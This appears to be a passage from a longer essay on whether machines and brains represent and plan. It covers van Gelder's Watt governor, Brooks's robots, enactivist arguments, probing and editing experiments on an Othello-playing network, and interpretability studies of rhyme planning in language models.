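James Watt's centrifugal governor does none of this. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation:

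d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, *n* depends on the gearing, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction in the hinges. The first term is the spin throwing the arms outwards, the second is gravity pulling them back, and the third is friction slowing them down. At a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = *g*/*l*(*n*ω)². Arms 30 centimetres long, for example, settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 53 degrees when it makes 70.

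The engine's speed has its own equation, which includes the arms' angle, θ, because the arms set the valve. Each variable appears in the equation for the other, and both change all the time. Van Gelder thinks cognition may be more like this than like the step-by-step procedure. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) defends the idea that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, as an open empirical hypothesis.

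### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder calls it misleading to say that the arms represent the engine's speed. Bechtel answers his arguments one at a time in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder observes that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that what matters is whether their explanation relies on one thing standing in for another, whatever words they use. A flywheel's speed can't work a valve directly. Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use, and anyone who doesn't see this hasn't understood the device.

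Van Gelder also says that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation, and that there isn't really a correlation anyway. The arms take time to swing, so except when the engine runs steadily they are always a little behind. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough. On his account, a representation also needs a user, and here the user is the valve mechanism. As for the delay, a representation can be out of date or simply wrong. He borrows an example from Millikan, in which an instrument built to detect radiation leaks has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks. (The computational governor has the same problem with delay, since its engine may have changed speed by the time it finishes calculating, and nobody doubts that its numbers stand for speed.)

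Van Gelder's deepest argument is that a Watt governor's arm angle and the engine's speed determine each other at every moment, and that representation is too simple a notion for this relationship. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing can't represent another while also changing it. The bent strip in a thermostat, for example, tracks the room's temperature and helps change it.

Bechtel's argument seems the stronger one. Suppose rust jams the arms at 34 degrees while the engine speeds up. The valve stays where it was and the engine races, and we would naturally explain this by saying that the arms still indicated 60 turns a minute. But his argument relies on a very undemanding notion of representation, which the thermostat also meets, and on a function that Watt gave the arms. William Ramsey, among others, asks considerably more of a representation. Bechtel calls such states low-level representations,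 and leaves open how much behaviour needs anything more sophisticated. He mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's view that long-range planning does, because the things being planned for aren't there to respond to. An engine's speed is always there for the governor's arms to respond to, so the governor can't show that planning works without representations.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tested how much a machine could do without a model of its surroundings. Robots of the time usually built a detailed internal map, used it to plan, and then moved, often very slowly. Brooks built his from layers that each connected sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers all ran at once, and no part of the robot combined their results into a single model.

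Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found a can steered the robot until its arm was in front of the can, but sent the arm no message that a can was there. The arm started reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Someone watching might well have said that Herbert knew where the can was and intended to pick it up. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks says that only an observer imputes a central representation to robots like these.

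Maturana made a similar claim about cats, but Brooks could check his by opening the robot. He was right that it contained no central map, but it is less clear that it contained no representations at all. By Bechtel's standard, the signal from the infrared beam stands for something between the fingers, and the hand uses it as a sign that something is there. Brooks disagreed because he thought the robot's parts just passed meaningless numbers to one another. That would be a good reason to deny that the robot had a central model written in symbols, but the parts of the computational governor also just pass numbers to one another.

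The approach also runs into trouble when the robot has to deal with something it can't currently sense. To go back for a can it passed yesterday in another room, the robot needs a lasting state that depends on where the can was. Maja Matarić, a student of Brooks's, built a robot called Toto that kept a record of the landmarks it passed and used the record to find its way back to them. The record was still a map, even though it was spread across many small behaviours instead of stored in one place.

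### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing enactivism* that a state may have no content even if it varies with something in the world and guides what the system does. The mercury in a thermometer varies reliably with temperature, but that isn't enough to make its state correct or incorrect. They call explaining what else is needed the hard problem of content, and think that nobody has solved it with the resources of natural science.

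Millikan makes the obvious addition, which is a function. Some cells in a frog's retina fire faster when a small dark blob moves across its view, and Bechtel points out that the frog then responds in a way suited to catching a bug. Scientists therefore call the cells bug detectors instead of moving-blob detectors. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the cells have failed at what evolution selected them for.

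Hutto and Myin can accept all of this, but they deny that a failed response is a false statement inside the frog. Nearly every small moving blob in the ponds where frogs evolved was both a bug and food, so natural selection would have favoured the same cells whether we say they detect bugs or food. On their view, the frog responds to bugs without representing them as anything. The basic minds of animals and people have no content, and only minds shaped by language and shared culture do. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa asked what the brain does, then, if it doesn't process information or transform representations. Hutto and Myin's general answer, in *Evolving Enactivism*, is that an organism can be sensitive to things that vary together without any part of it representing that they do.

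Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that the problem is real but that philosophers solved it long ago, with theories that never relied on covariation alone. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of holding brains to a stricter standard than language. If they applied the same standard to both, they would have to either deny content to words or grant it to brains.

The second half of this reply is hard to escape. People who correct one another's statements are also organisms with an evolutionary history, responding to things that vary together. If those ingredients can't produce truth and falsehood in a frog, it needs explaining how they do so in a village. Still, Hutto and Myin are right that the frog's history doesn't decide between "bug", "food" and "small moving thing". A defender of content can accept that the frog's state is only roughly about any of these and still say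 that it was wrong about the pellet. (Frances Egan takes a different way out, and treats content as a gloss that scientists add for their own purposes.)

### No help in separating brains from computers

None of these arguments supports the common view that people have beliefs and representations and machines don't. Churchland's argument is about folk psychology, whether it is applied to people or machines. If he is right, neither people nor language models have beliefs, and the difference between them must lie elsewhere. He expected that people would eventually make real artificial intelligence, as nuclear physicists have made tiny amounts of real gold, but he doubted that they would do it by copying the outward signs of intelligence, as alchemists copied the shine of gold. The residents of Smallville, with their files of English sentences labelled as memories and plans, look like the kind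 of copy he had in mind, while the language model inside them, with its long lists of numbers, looks more like his speculative picture of the brain.

Van Gelder and Brooks would come close to reversing the usual view that brains represent things and machines are only described that way. Van Gelder's example of a device that represents works by measuring, storing numbers and calculating, as ordinary computers do, and he thinks brains resemble his example of a device that doesn't represent. By his standard, a chess program that stores a position and searches through possible moves has representations, while a fielder running for a ball may have none.

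Hutto and Myin do distinguish minds that have a language and a culture from minds that don't. They put adult human beings in the first group and frogs, babies and Herbert in the second. It isn't obvious where a language model belongs. Its training text comes entirely from people who use language to inform and correct one another, but the model didn't grow up among them. Someone who wants to exclude it from the first group has to explain what taking part in a language requires, and why learning from the text people have written isn't enough.

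So anyone who wants to drop these words only for machines needs a separate argument that machines differ from brains in a relevant way, such as Cao's about living tissue or the enactivists' about self-maintenance.

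## When does a neural network represent something?

The arms of Watt's governor and the bug detectors in a frog's eye both vary with something outside them and help determine what the engine or the frog does next. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make them representations. An artificial neural network is easier to test than a frog, because researchers can read every number inside it and change any of them while it runs.

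### What does a representation have to do?

In machine learning, people often call any internal state of a network a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey objects that a word this broad explains nothing, since it covers every cause between input and output. His example is the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger and causes the shot, but we can explain all of this without saying that the pin represents the trigger.

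Ramsey therefore asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one, which he calls the job description challenge. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, he discusses a machine that finds "P" and "if P then Q" in its memory and writes "Q". If P means that it's raining and Q means that someone needs to drive to work, the machine seems to reason as a commuter might. But like the man in Searle's Chinese room, it responds only to the shapes of the symbols, so it is hard to see what their meaning contributes. The challenge is easier to meet for a map. Drivers reach their destinations because the lines on the map match the layout of the streets, and an explanation of their success has to mention that match.

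Scientists don't have a settled answer either. In a survey published in 2023, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery gave more than 700 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers descriptions of brains responding to stimuli. They asked how well phrases such as "represents", "about" and "carries information" described the relation between the brain activity and the stimulus. The three professions gave similar answers, but the respondents seemed unsure which activity involved representation, and they preferred purely causal descriptions. Favela and Machery discuss reforming the concept or dropping it. We therefore can't settle the matter for networks by copying how neuroscientists use the word, though the results don't show that brains lack representations.

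### Information, use and error

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea starts from what a system achieves. A task function, in his terms, is something a system does robustly, across varied circumstances, because natural selection or learning has stabilised it. A squirrel that has learned to reach a bird feeder from many starting points is an example. Suppose that a state in the squirrel's brain correlates with the feeder's position, and that the squirrel arrives because its route depends on this state. On Shea's account, the state then represents the feeder's position. The relevant correlation is the one that explains how the squirrel succeeds, and a state that doesn't match the feeder's position can explain why it sometimes fails. (A matching structure, as in a map, can do the same work as a correlation.)

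Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas like these into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that different theories can share, and doesn't claim that they are a complete definition.

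Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions close to the first two but drops the one about misrepresentation. He thinks its supporters tie representation too closely to success, because someone can fail with a correct representation or succeed with an incorrect one. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even if the map is perfect. Another driver may do very well with a map that gets only the highways right, as long as she stays on them.

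This shows that we can't detect errors just by counting failures. But the second driver's map is still wrong about the side streets, so it can misrepresent them. Yetman's examples therefore don't show that something could represent the streets without being able to misrepresent them.

### What a probe can find

The information in the first criterion is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

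I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square on a board is equally likely to be full or empty, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If a signal inside a network gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the square is full or empty, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about the square. Yetman points out that this measure is symmetrical, so the square carries the same amount of information about the signal, but nobody thinks that the square represents the network.

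Researchers look for such information by training a probe. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and label each record with the property of interest, such as whether the input was in English or French. The probe, a separate and usually much simpler program, learns to predict the label from the activations. If it predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

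The network may still not use that information. A botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't do anything with the information. A powerful probe can even extract a property that the network's later layers couldn't extract from the same activations. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a clever friend's success in following the clues doesn't show that you could follow them, but a child's success does. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, especially linear ones, which take weighted sums of the activations and pick the label with the highest total.

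A probe may also detect a different property from the one its makers intended. Yetman describes work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. The probes had probably learned to detect a property that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

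To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. In one of Harding's examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does this by using a record that "man" is singular, erasing the record should make the two forms about equally likely. If the model switched to the past tense instead, that wouldn't be evidence that it had used the record. The edit to the activations should also leave other information intact. The same activations can carry information about both number and grammatical structure, so an imprecise edit might disrupt the structure too and give a misleading result.

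### A network that never saw a board

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*). The model is old and tiny by current standards, but it remains a useful case because the researchers knew exactly what there was to represent.

Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and which moves are legal depends on the current colours.

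The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four middle squares start full). The lists did not state that the words named squares, that C4 was next to C5, or that there were discs or colours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from championships. They trained both only to predict the next move.

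On games it hadn't seen, the network trained on random games gave an illegal move as its first choice 0.01% of the time. The network trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29%. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another on games that never started with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on ordinary games was 0.02%.

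Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network doesn't work like a lookup table. It isn't yet evidence of a board inside the network, because good behaviour can have more than one cause. In his example, a woman who finds her way to a school by a new route may have used a map, or she may have tried every street.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Answering "empty" every time would be wrong for about half the squares. Linear probes did better, but even the best misclassified about 20% of squares, not much better than similar probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of calculation got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time. This means it couldn't work out the board that accurately from just any activations that depended on the moves, so the trained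 network's activations clearly carried information about the board.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose the top row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row, so it would be illegal unless it trapped white discs along another line. So if the network uses the state that the probe reads as "white" to work out which moves are legal, changing that state to "black" should remove the move from its predictions.

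The researchers gave the network part of a game, stopped it partway through its calculation, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to the new colour. Then they let the calculation continue. In one example, the next layer changed the square back to its original colour, presumably because later layers could still use unedited information from earlier ones. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer.

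If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal ones missing from it. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

They then tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the network's training led to such a board, so it could hardly have memorized the right moves. The state that the probe reads must affect the predictions much as the position of the discs determines which moves are legal. This meets Harding's second criterion about as clearly as any published result does.

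### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were looking for whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network to find whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, with up to 99.6% accuracy. The network has to predict moves for both sides in turn, and the rule for trapping discs is the same for both, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful categories than "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a weighted sum that works for ownership fails for colour.

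Because each category corresponds to a direction in the activations, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board much more simply. They added a multiple of the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, or of the "empty" direction to remove a disc. The table gives the average number of errors, counted by the rules as they apply to the edited board.

| Edit | Without editing the network | After editing it |
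|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, boards that can occur (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, boards that can't occur (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues also found that the representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the legal moves from this representation, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, however, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may rely on a shortcut. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in late positions, and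 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or makes a rough guess early and refines it with the board.

Later work has found the same kind of information in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and say that the models learned very similar board features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But similar features are mainly evidence that the models contain information about the board, and the strongest evidence that a network uses this information still comes from the editing experiments.

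### Could the network be wrong about the board?

Suppose there is a white disc on E6, but the network is in the state that normally goes with a black disc there. We would naturally say that the network has misrepresented E6. But someone could reply that the state means "black, or white after an unusual series of moves", and is therefore correct. If we can always broaden what a state means in this way, no state can ever be wrong.

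Shea's approach gives us a reason not to do this. Training kept the weights that helped to predict legal moves, and the state for E6 helps with this because it usually occurs when the disc is black. The later layers also treat the disc as black whenever the state occurs. If it occurs when the disc is white, the network is likely to predict moves that are illegal. "Black" therefore helps to explain both the usual success and the occasional failure. On the broader content, the state would be correct even when it led the network to make an illegal move, so we would need some other explanation for the failure. (Strictly, we should say "mine" or "yours" instead of "black", but this doesn't affect the argument.)

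Harding suggests how to test for a real error. She imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher should change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If the model then judges the sentence grammatical, this supports the researcher's explanation.

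The same test would suit the championship network, because more than one in twenty of its first choices are illegal. We could take a position in which it makes an illegal move, find a square that the probe reports wrongly, correct only that square, and see whether the network now makes a legal move. Li and colleagues mostly did the reverse, giving the network a wrong board and showing that its moves then fitted that board. Their experiment shows how an error about the board would affect the network's moves, but not how many of its ordinary mistakes come from such errors.

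We would also have to check that the mistake wasn't the probe's. If the probe decodes the wrong board but the network still predicts the right moves, the probe may have misread the activations, or the network may have used a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate near the end of games, and they couldn't tell whether the network had failed to work out the full board or no longer needed it.

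The network is wrong only by a standard that people chose, since Li and colleagues decided to train it on legal games. But that training is a fact about the network's history, like the purpose a calculator was built for, and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the network now. An enactivist would still object that nothing is at stake for the network.

### The board, or the moves that led to it?

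The list of moves determines the position of the discs, so any state that carries information about the board also carries information about the moves. Since the network only ever received moves, it may seem safer to say only that it represents patterns of earlier moves.

But different series of moves can lead to the same position, and one fixed probe for a square works across all kinds of games. The state it reads therefore seems to keep the position these histories share. No series of legal moves produces the impossible boards, so an edited state can represent such a board as a position but not as the moves that led to it. The network still predicts the right moves for that position.

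In Othello, the disc on a square belongs to the player whose move last affected that square. So if the network's state for E6 means that the opponent made the last move to affect E6, that is almost the same as meaning that the opponent's disc is there. Someone who thinks the network represents moves rather than the board could still prefer the first description. It fits even an impossible board, since each square could have had such a history, although all of them together couldn't.

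The more serious alternative is that the network represents less than the whole board. A network trained to predict legal moves needs to distinguish two positions only if they allow different moves, now or later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often allowed the same next moves as the true one. We would expect this if the models mainly keep track of what matters for legal moves. The finding doesn't invalidate the editing results, but it suggests that saying "the network represents the board" can overstate how much of the board the network represents.

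The board also needn't be physical. Most of the games in the random training set existed only as computer-generated lists of moves, so there were no physical discs for the network to represent correctly or incorrectly. If the network represents anything, it represents a position in a game, much as a blindfold chess player can think about a position that isn't on any board. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. Harding avoids the same question by asking only what a state represents relative to a particular task. Success with Othello therefore doesn't show whether a language model's states can represent things in the world, such as Paris.

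### Paris and New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied similar methods to two much larger models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They might tell a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

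To read the activations without training a probe, the researchers inserted those from each step of the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted this as a sign of Paris in the original activations. The city that turned up more often across all the layers and steps predicted the model's final answer. When the researchers strengthened one of the two candidates inside the model, they steered the answer to it in 67 to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

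These results are evidence of both information and use, although the steering was less reliable than in Othello. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the internal states beliefs, which is harder to justify. The state for an Othello square represents what is on that square, so it can be wrong. A state that makes a model write about Paris may represent only Paris, and not any claim about it that could be true or false. The model might be considering Paris, rejecting it, or treating it as the capital. The researchers average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but the experiment would be stronger evidence of belief if they could distinguish "Paris is the capital" from "Paris isn't the capital" inside the model.

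### Is the content only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan can accept the results of all these experiments without accepting that content is part of how the network works. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. She regards talk about the things around us as a gloss that theorists add to connect the mathematics with an ability they want to explain.

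One of her examples is David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, an early stage of vision smooths the pattern of light on the retina and finds where brightness changes most sharply. In our surroundings, these changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so theorists say the resulting states represent edges. If sharp changes in brightness usually came from something else, such as shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but theorists would describe it differently.

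On this view, the Othello network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, and a complete theory of it would include only those. We say that some of the numbers represent a disc on E6 because we want to know how the network predicts legal moves. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with an example from physics. If part of a network held the square of the distance between two planets, we could say that it represented distance indirectly or squared distance directly. Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance, so that may be the more natural description for the network, even if people find it odd.

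A realist such as Shea would reply that the gloss has to fit facts that don't depend on any theorist's choice. The state for E6 varies with the position in the game, training kept the state because it varies in this way, and the network predicts legal moves partly because its later layers depend on it. We can use the list of calculations to work out which numbers the network will produce, but not to explain why those numbers keep matching the legal moves in games that weren't in its training. To explain that, we have to mention how the numbers relate to the game.

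Egan could agree that those relations exist and still say that our interests determine which of them we call the content. This is plausible when the candidate contents are similar, such as "the opponent's disc is on E6" and "the opponent was the last to affect E6", since the network's behaviour fits both equally well. It is much less plausible when they are very different. Dewhurst's chess computer and its stock-market twin compute the same function, but the chess computer has never had any success in the stock market, so its states can't explain such success, however we describe them.

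## What must a system do to count as planning?

The Othello network keeps track of discs already on the board. Planning concerns moves that nobody has made yet, so a system could represent the present very well and still not plan. Engineers define the task precisely. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes automated planning as finding a sequence of actions that transforms an initial state into a goal state. The sequence is the plan, and an algorithm that finds one is a planner. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects on the state afterwards. For example, a truck can drive from one city to another only if it is in the first city and a road connects the two.

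### Three blocks and three moves

AI researchers have used the following puzzle since the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another uncovered block. A is stuck under C, so there are three possible first moves:

| First move | Shortest way to finish | Total moves |
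|---|---|---|
| B onto C | B back to the table, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| C onto B | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 4 |
| C to the table | B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

Moving B onto C achieves half the goal at once, so a program that looked only one move ahead might choose it. A program that looks further rejects it, because it leaves A at the bottom when A belongs at the top. Once C is on the table, putting A onto B achieves the other half of the goal, but A would have to come off again before B could go onto C. As *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out, a planner has to rebuild a tower from the bottom up.

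The search generates block arrangements that never occur, and its first move depends on them. A woman does something similar when she compares a bus and a taxi the evening before her trip. But three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a programmer could store a finished plan for each of the 12 that aren't the goal. A program that looked up its plan in this list would output the same three moves without considering or rejecting anything. As with Block's lookup table, the programmer would have worked out the outputs in advance.

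### What people add to the search

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people's plans involve commitment. Once the woman has settled on the 9:15 train, she stops considering other trains and arranges the rest of her morning around this one. She will also revise her plan if the bus doesn't come, and she cares whether she arrives. The block program doesn't commit to a plan in this way, revise it when something goes wrong, or care whether it succeeds.

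It isn't obvious that planning requires commitment, caring about the outcome, a goal of one's own or the chance to revise. A travel agent can plan a client's holiday in Wales without intending to go, so commitment seems necessary for planning *to do* something but not for planning *how* to do it. The agent may not care much about the holiday either. The client chose the destination, so an enactivist's objection that the block program's goal isn't its own would apply to the agent too. And someone who plans a treasure hunt and leaves before it starts has still planned it, though she has no chance to revise her plan.

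To count as planning, a system seems to need something in it that stands for a later step, and its earlier steps must depend on that thing. The case is much clearer if the system also compares alternatives. But even someone who can think of only one route is planning if she checks where it leads and would have dropped it had it led nowhere.

### A canoe and a penguin

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought that engineers misunderstood what plans do for people. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she studied pairs of people struggling with a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it treated whatever the users did as steps in that plan. But it could detect little more than which buttons they pressed and which covers they opened, so it often could not detect that they had misunderstood an instruction.

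Suchman compares a plan to the route a canoeist works out before entering a stretch of rapids. The canoeist might intend to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. Once she is in the rapids, she relies on her skill and responds to the current. The plan helps her start from a good position, but it doesn't control her strokes as a program controls a computer. Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action, and that people also use them afterwards to describe what they did.

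Suchman didn't deny that people plan. A canoeist who has decided to keep left starts on the left, so a later part of the route affects what she does first. Her argument shows that planning isn't the same as executing a program. It also gives us reason to be cautious about machines, because we can describe almost any successful behaviour afterwards as carrying out a plan.

Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT built Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo, and presented it in 1987. In the game, a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. If the penguin kicks a block, the block slides and can crush a bee. Someone who saw the penguin walk around a block, line it up with a bee and kick it might wrongly conclude that Pengi had planned an ambush.

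Pengi did not make or follow plans. Its visual system picked out things by their current role in the game, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and a fixed circuit used this information to select the next move. Once the penguin had walked around the block, the circuit responded to the new situation by kicking. Nothing in Pengi represented the kick while the penguin was still walking. The walk was a useful step towards crushing the bee because Agre and Chapman had designed the circuit well.

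### The rhyme before the line

Language models produce one token at a time, so they might work like Pengi, choosing each word only to suit the text so far. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic expected to find this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, wrote rhymes (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised this by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

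To see what happened inside the model, the researchers trained a second model to imitate its calculations using 30 million features, units that each tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active at the end of the first line. At the line break, before the first model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were also active.

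The researchers then went back to the original model and changed these features while it ran. Suppressing "rabbit" changed more than the last word of the line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains the word "like". Lindsey and colleagues explained that the "rabbit" features had made "like a" more likely by strengthening other features for comparisons, and that a comparison suits a line about hunger ending in "rabbit" but not one ending in "habit".

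The researchers also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the added word overrode the usual reason for choosing a last word in advance. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

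Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that their examples are cases where the method worked, and that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Even so, this goes well beyond Pengi. The model had an internal state that represented a word it hadn't written yet, and the words leading up to that word depended on this state. Lindsey and colleagues add that the model was considering several alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but this is less certain. Both words could be active without the model computing where each would lead. It would be better evidence of comparison if the model dropped "rabbit" whenever no sensible line could end with it.

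### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model is private. Several groups have looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if the same internal state has two effects. It must cause the model to produce a certain word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. Finding a future word in the model's activations isn't enough, because a probe can predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model needs no plan.

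Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were already active before the article, and switching such features off made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. Hanna and Ameisen found the same thing in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on a number the model hasn't written yet. They give this as their answer to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word.

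They found much less planning in couplets. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. These models mostly seemed to retrieve the sound to match only when the second line was nearly over.

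Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and concluded nearly the opposite, that such planning is universal. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete what was left. If the words in the middle prepare for the rhyme, the model should produce the right rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. Every model did. Changing the activations also changed the middle of the line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but when steered toward words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

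In most of these models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line. There it may just have altered the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with, which would change the rhyme whether or not the model planned the second line. The removed-word test is better evidence, but a model could pass it by preparing only a word or two ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". So the two groups disagree partly about how much preparation to call planning.

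The line break is more informative, because it contains no word to rhyme with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations there in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect, because these models kept relying on the rhyming word itself and didn't use the information at the line break.

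Small models often complete tasks without any plan that researchers can find. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that the model's features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so it had improvised. But the same model planned on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" near the end of the instruction. A feature for that "1" was active early, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket too soon and its program failed.

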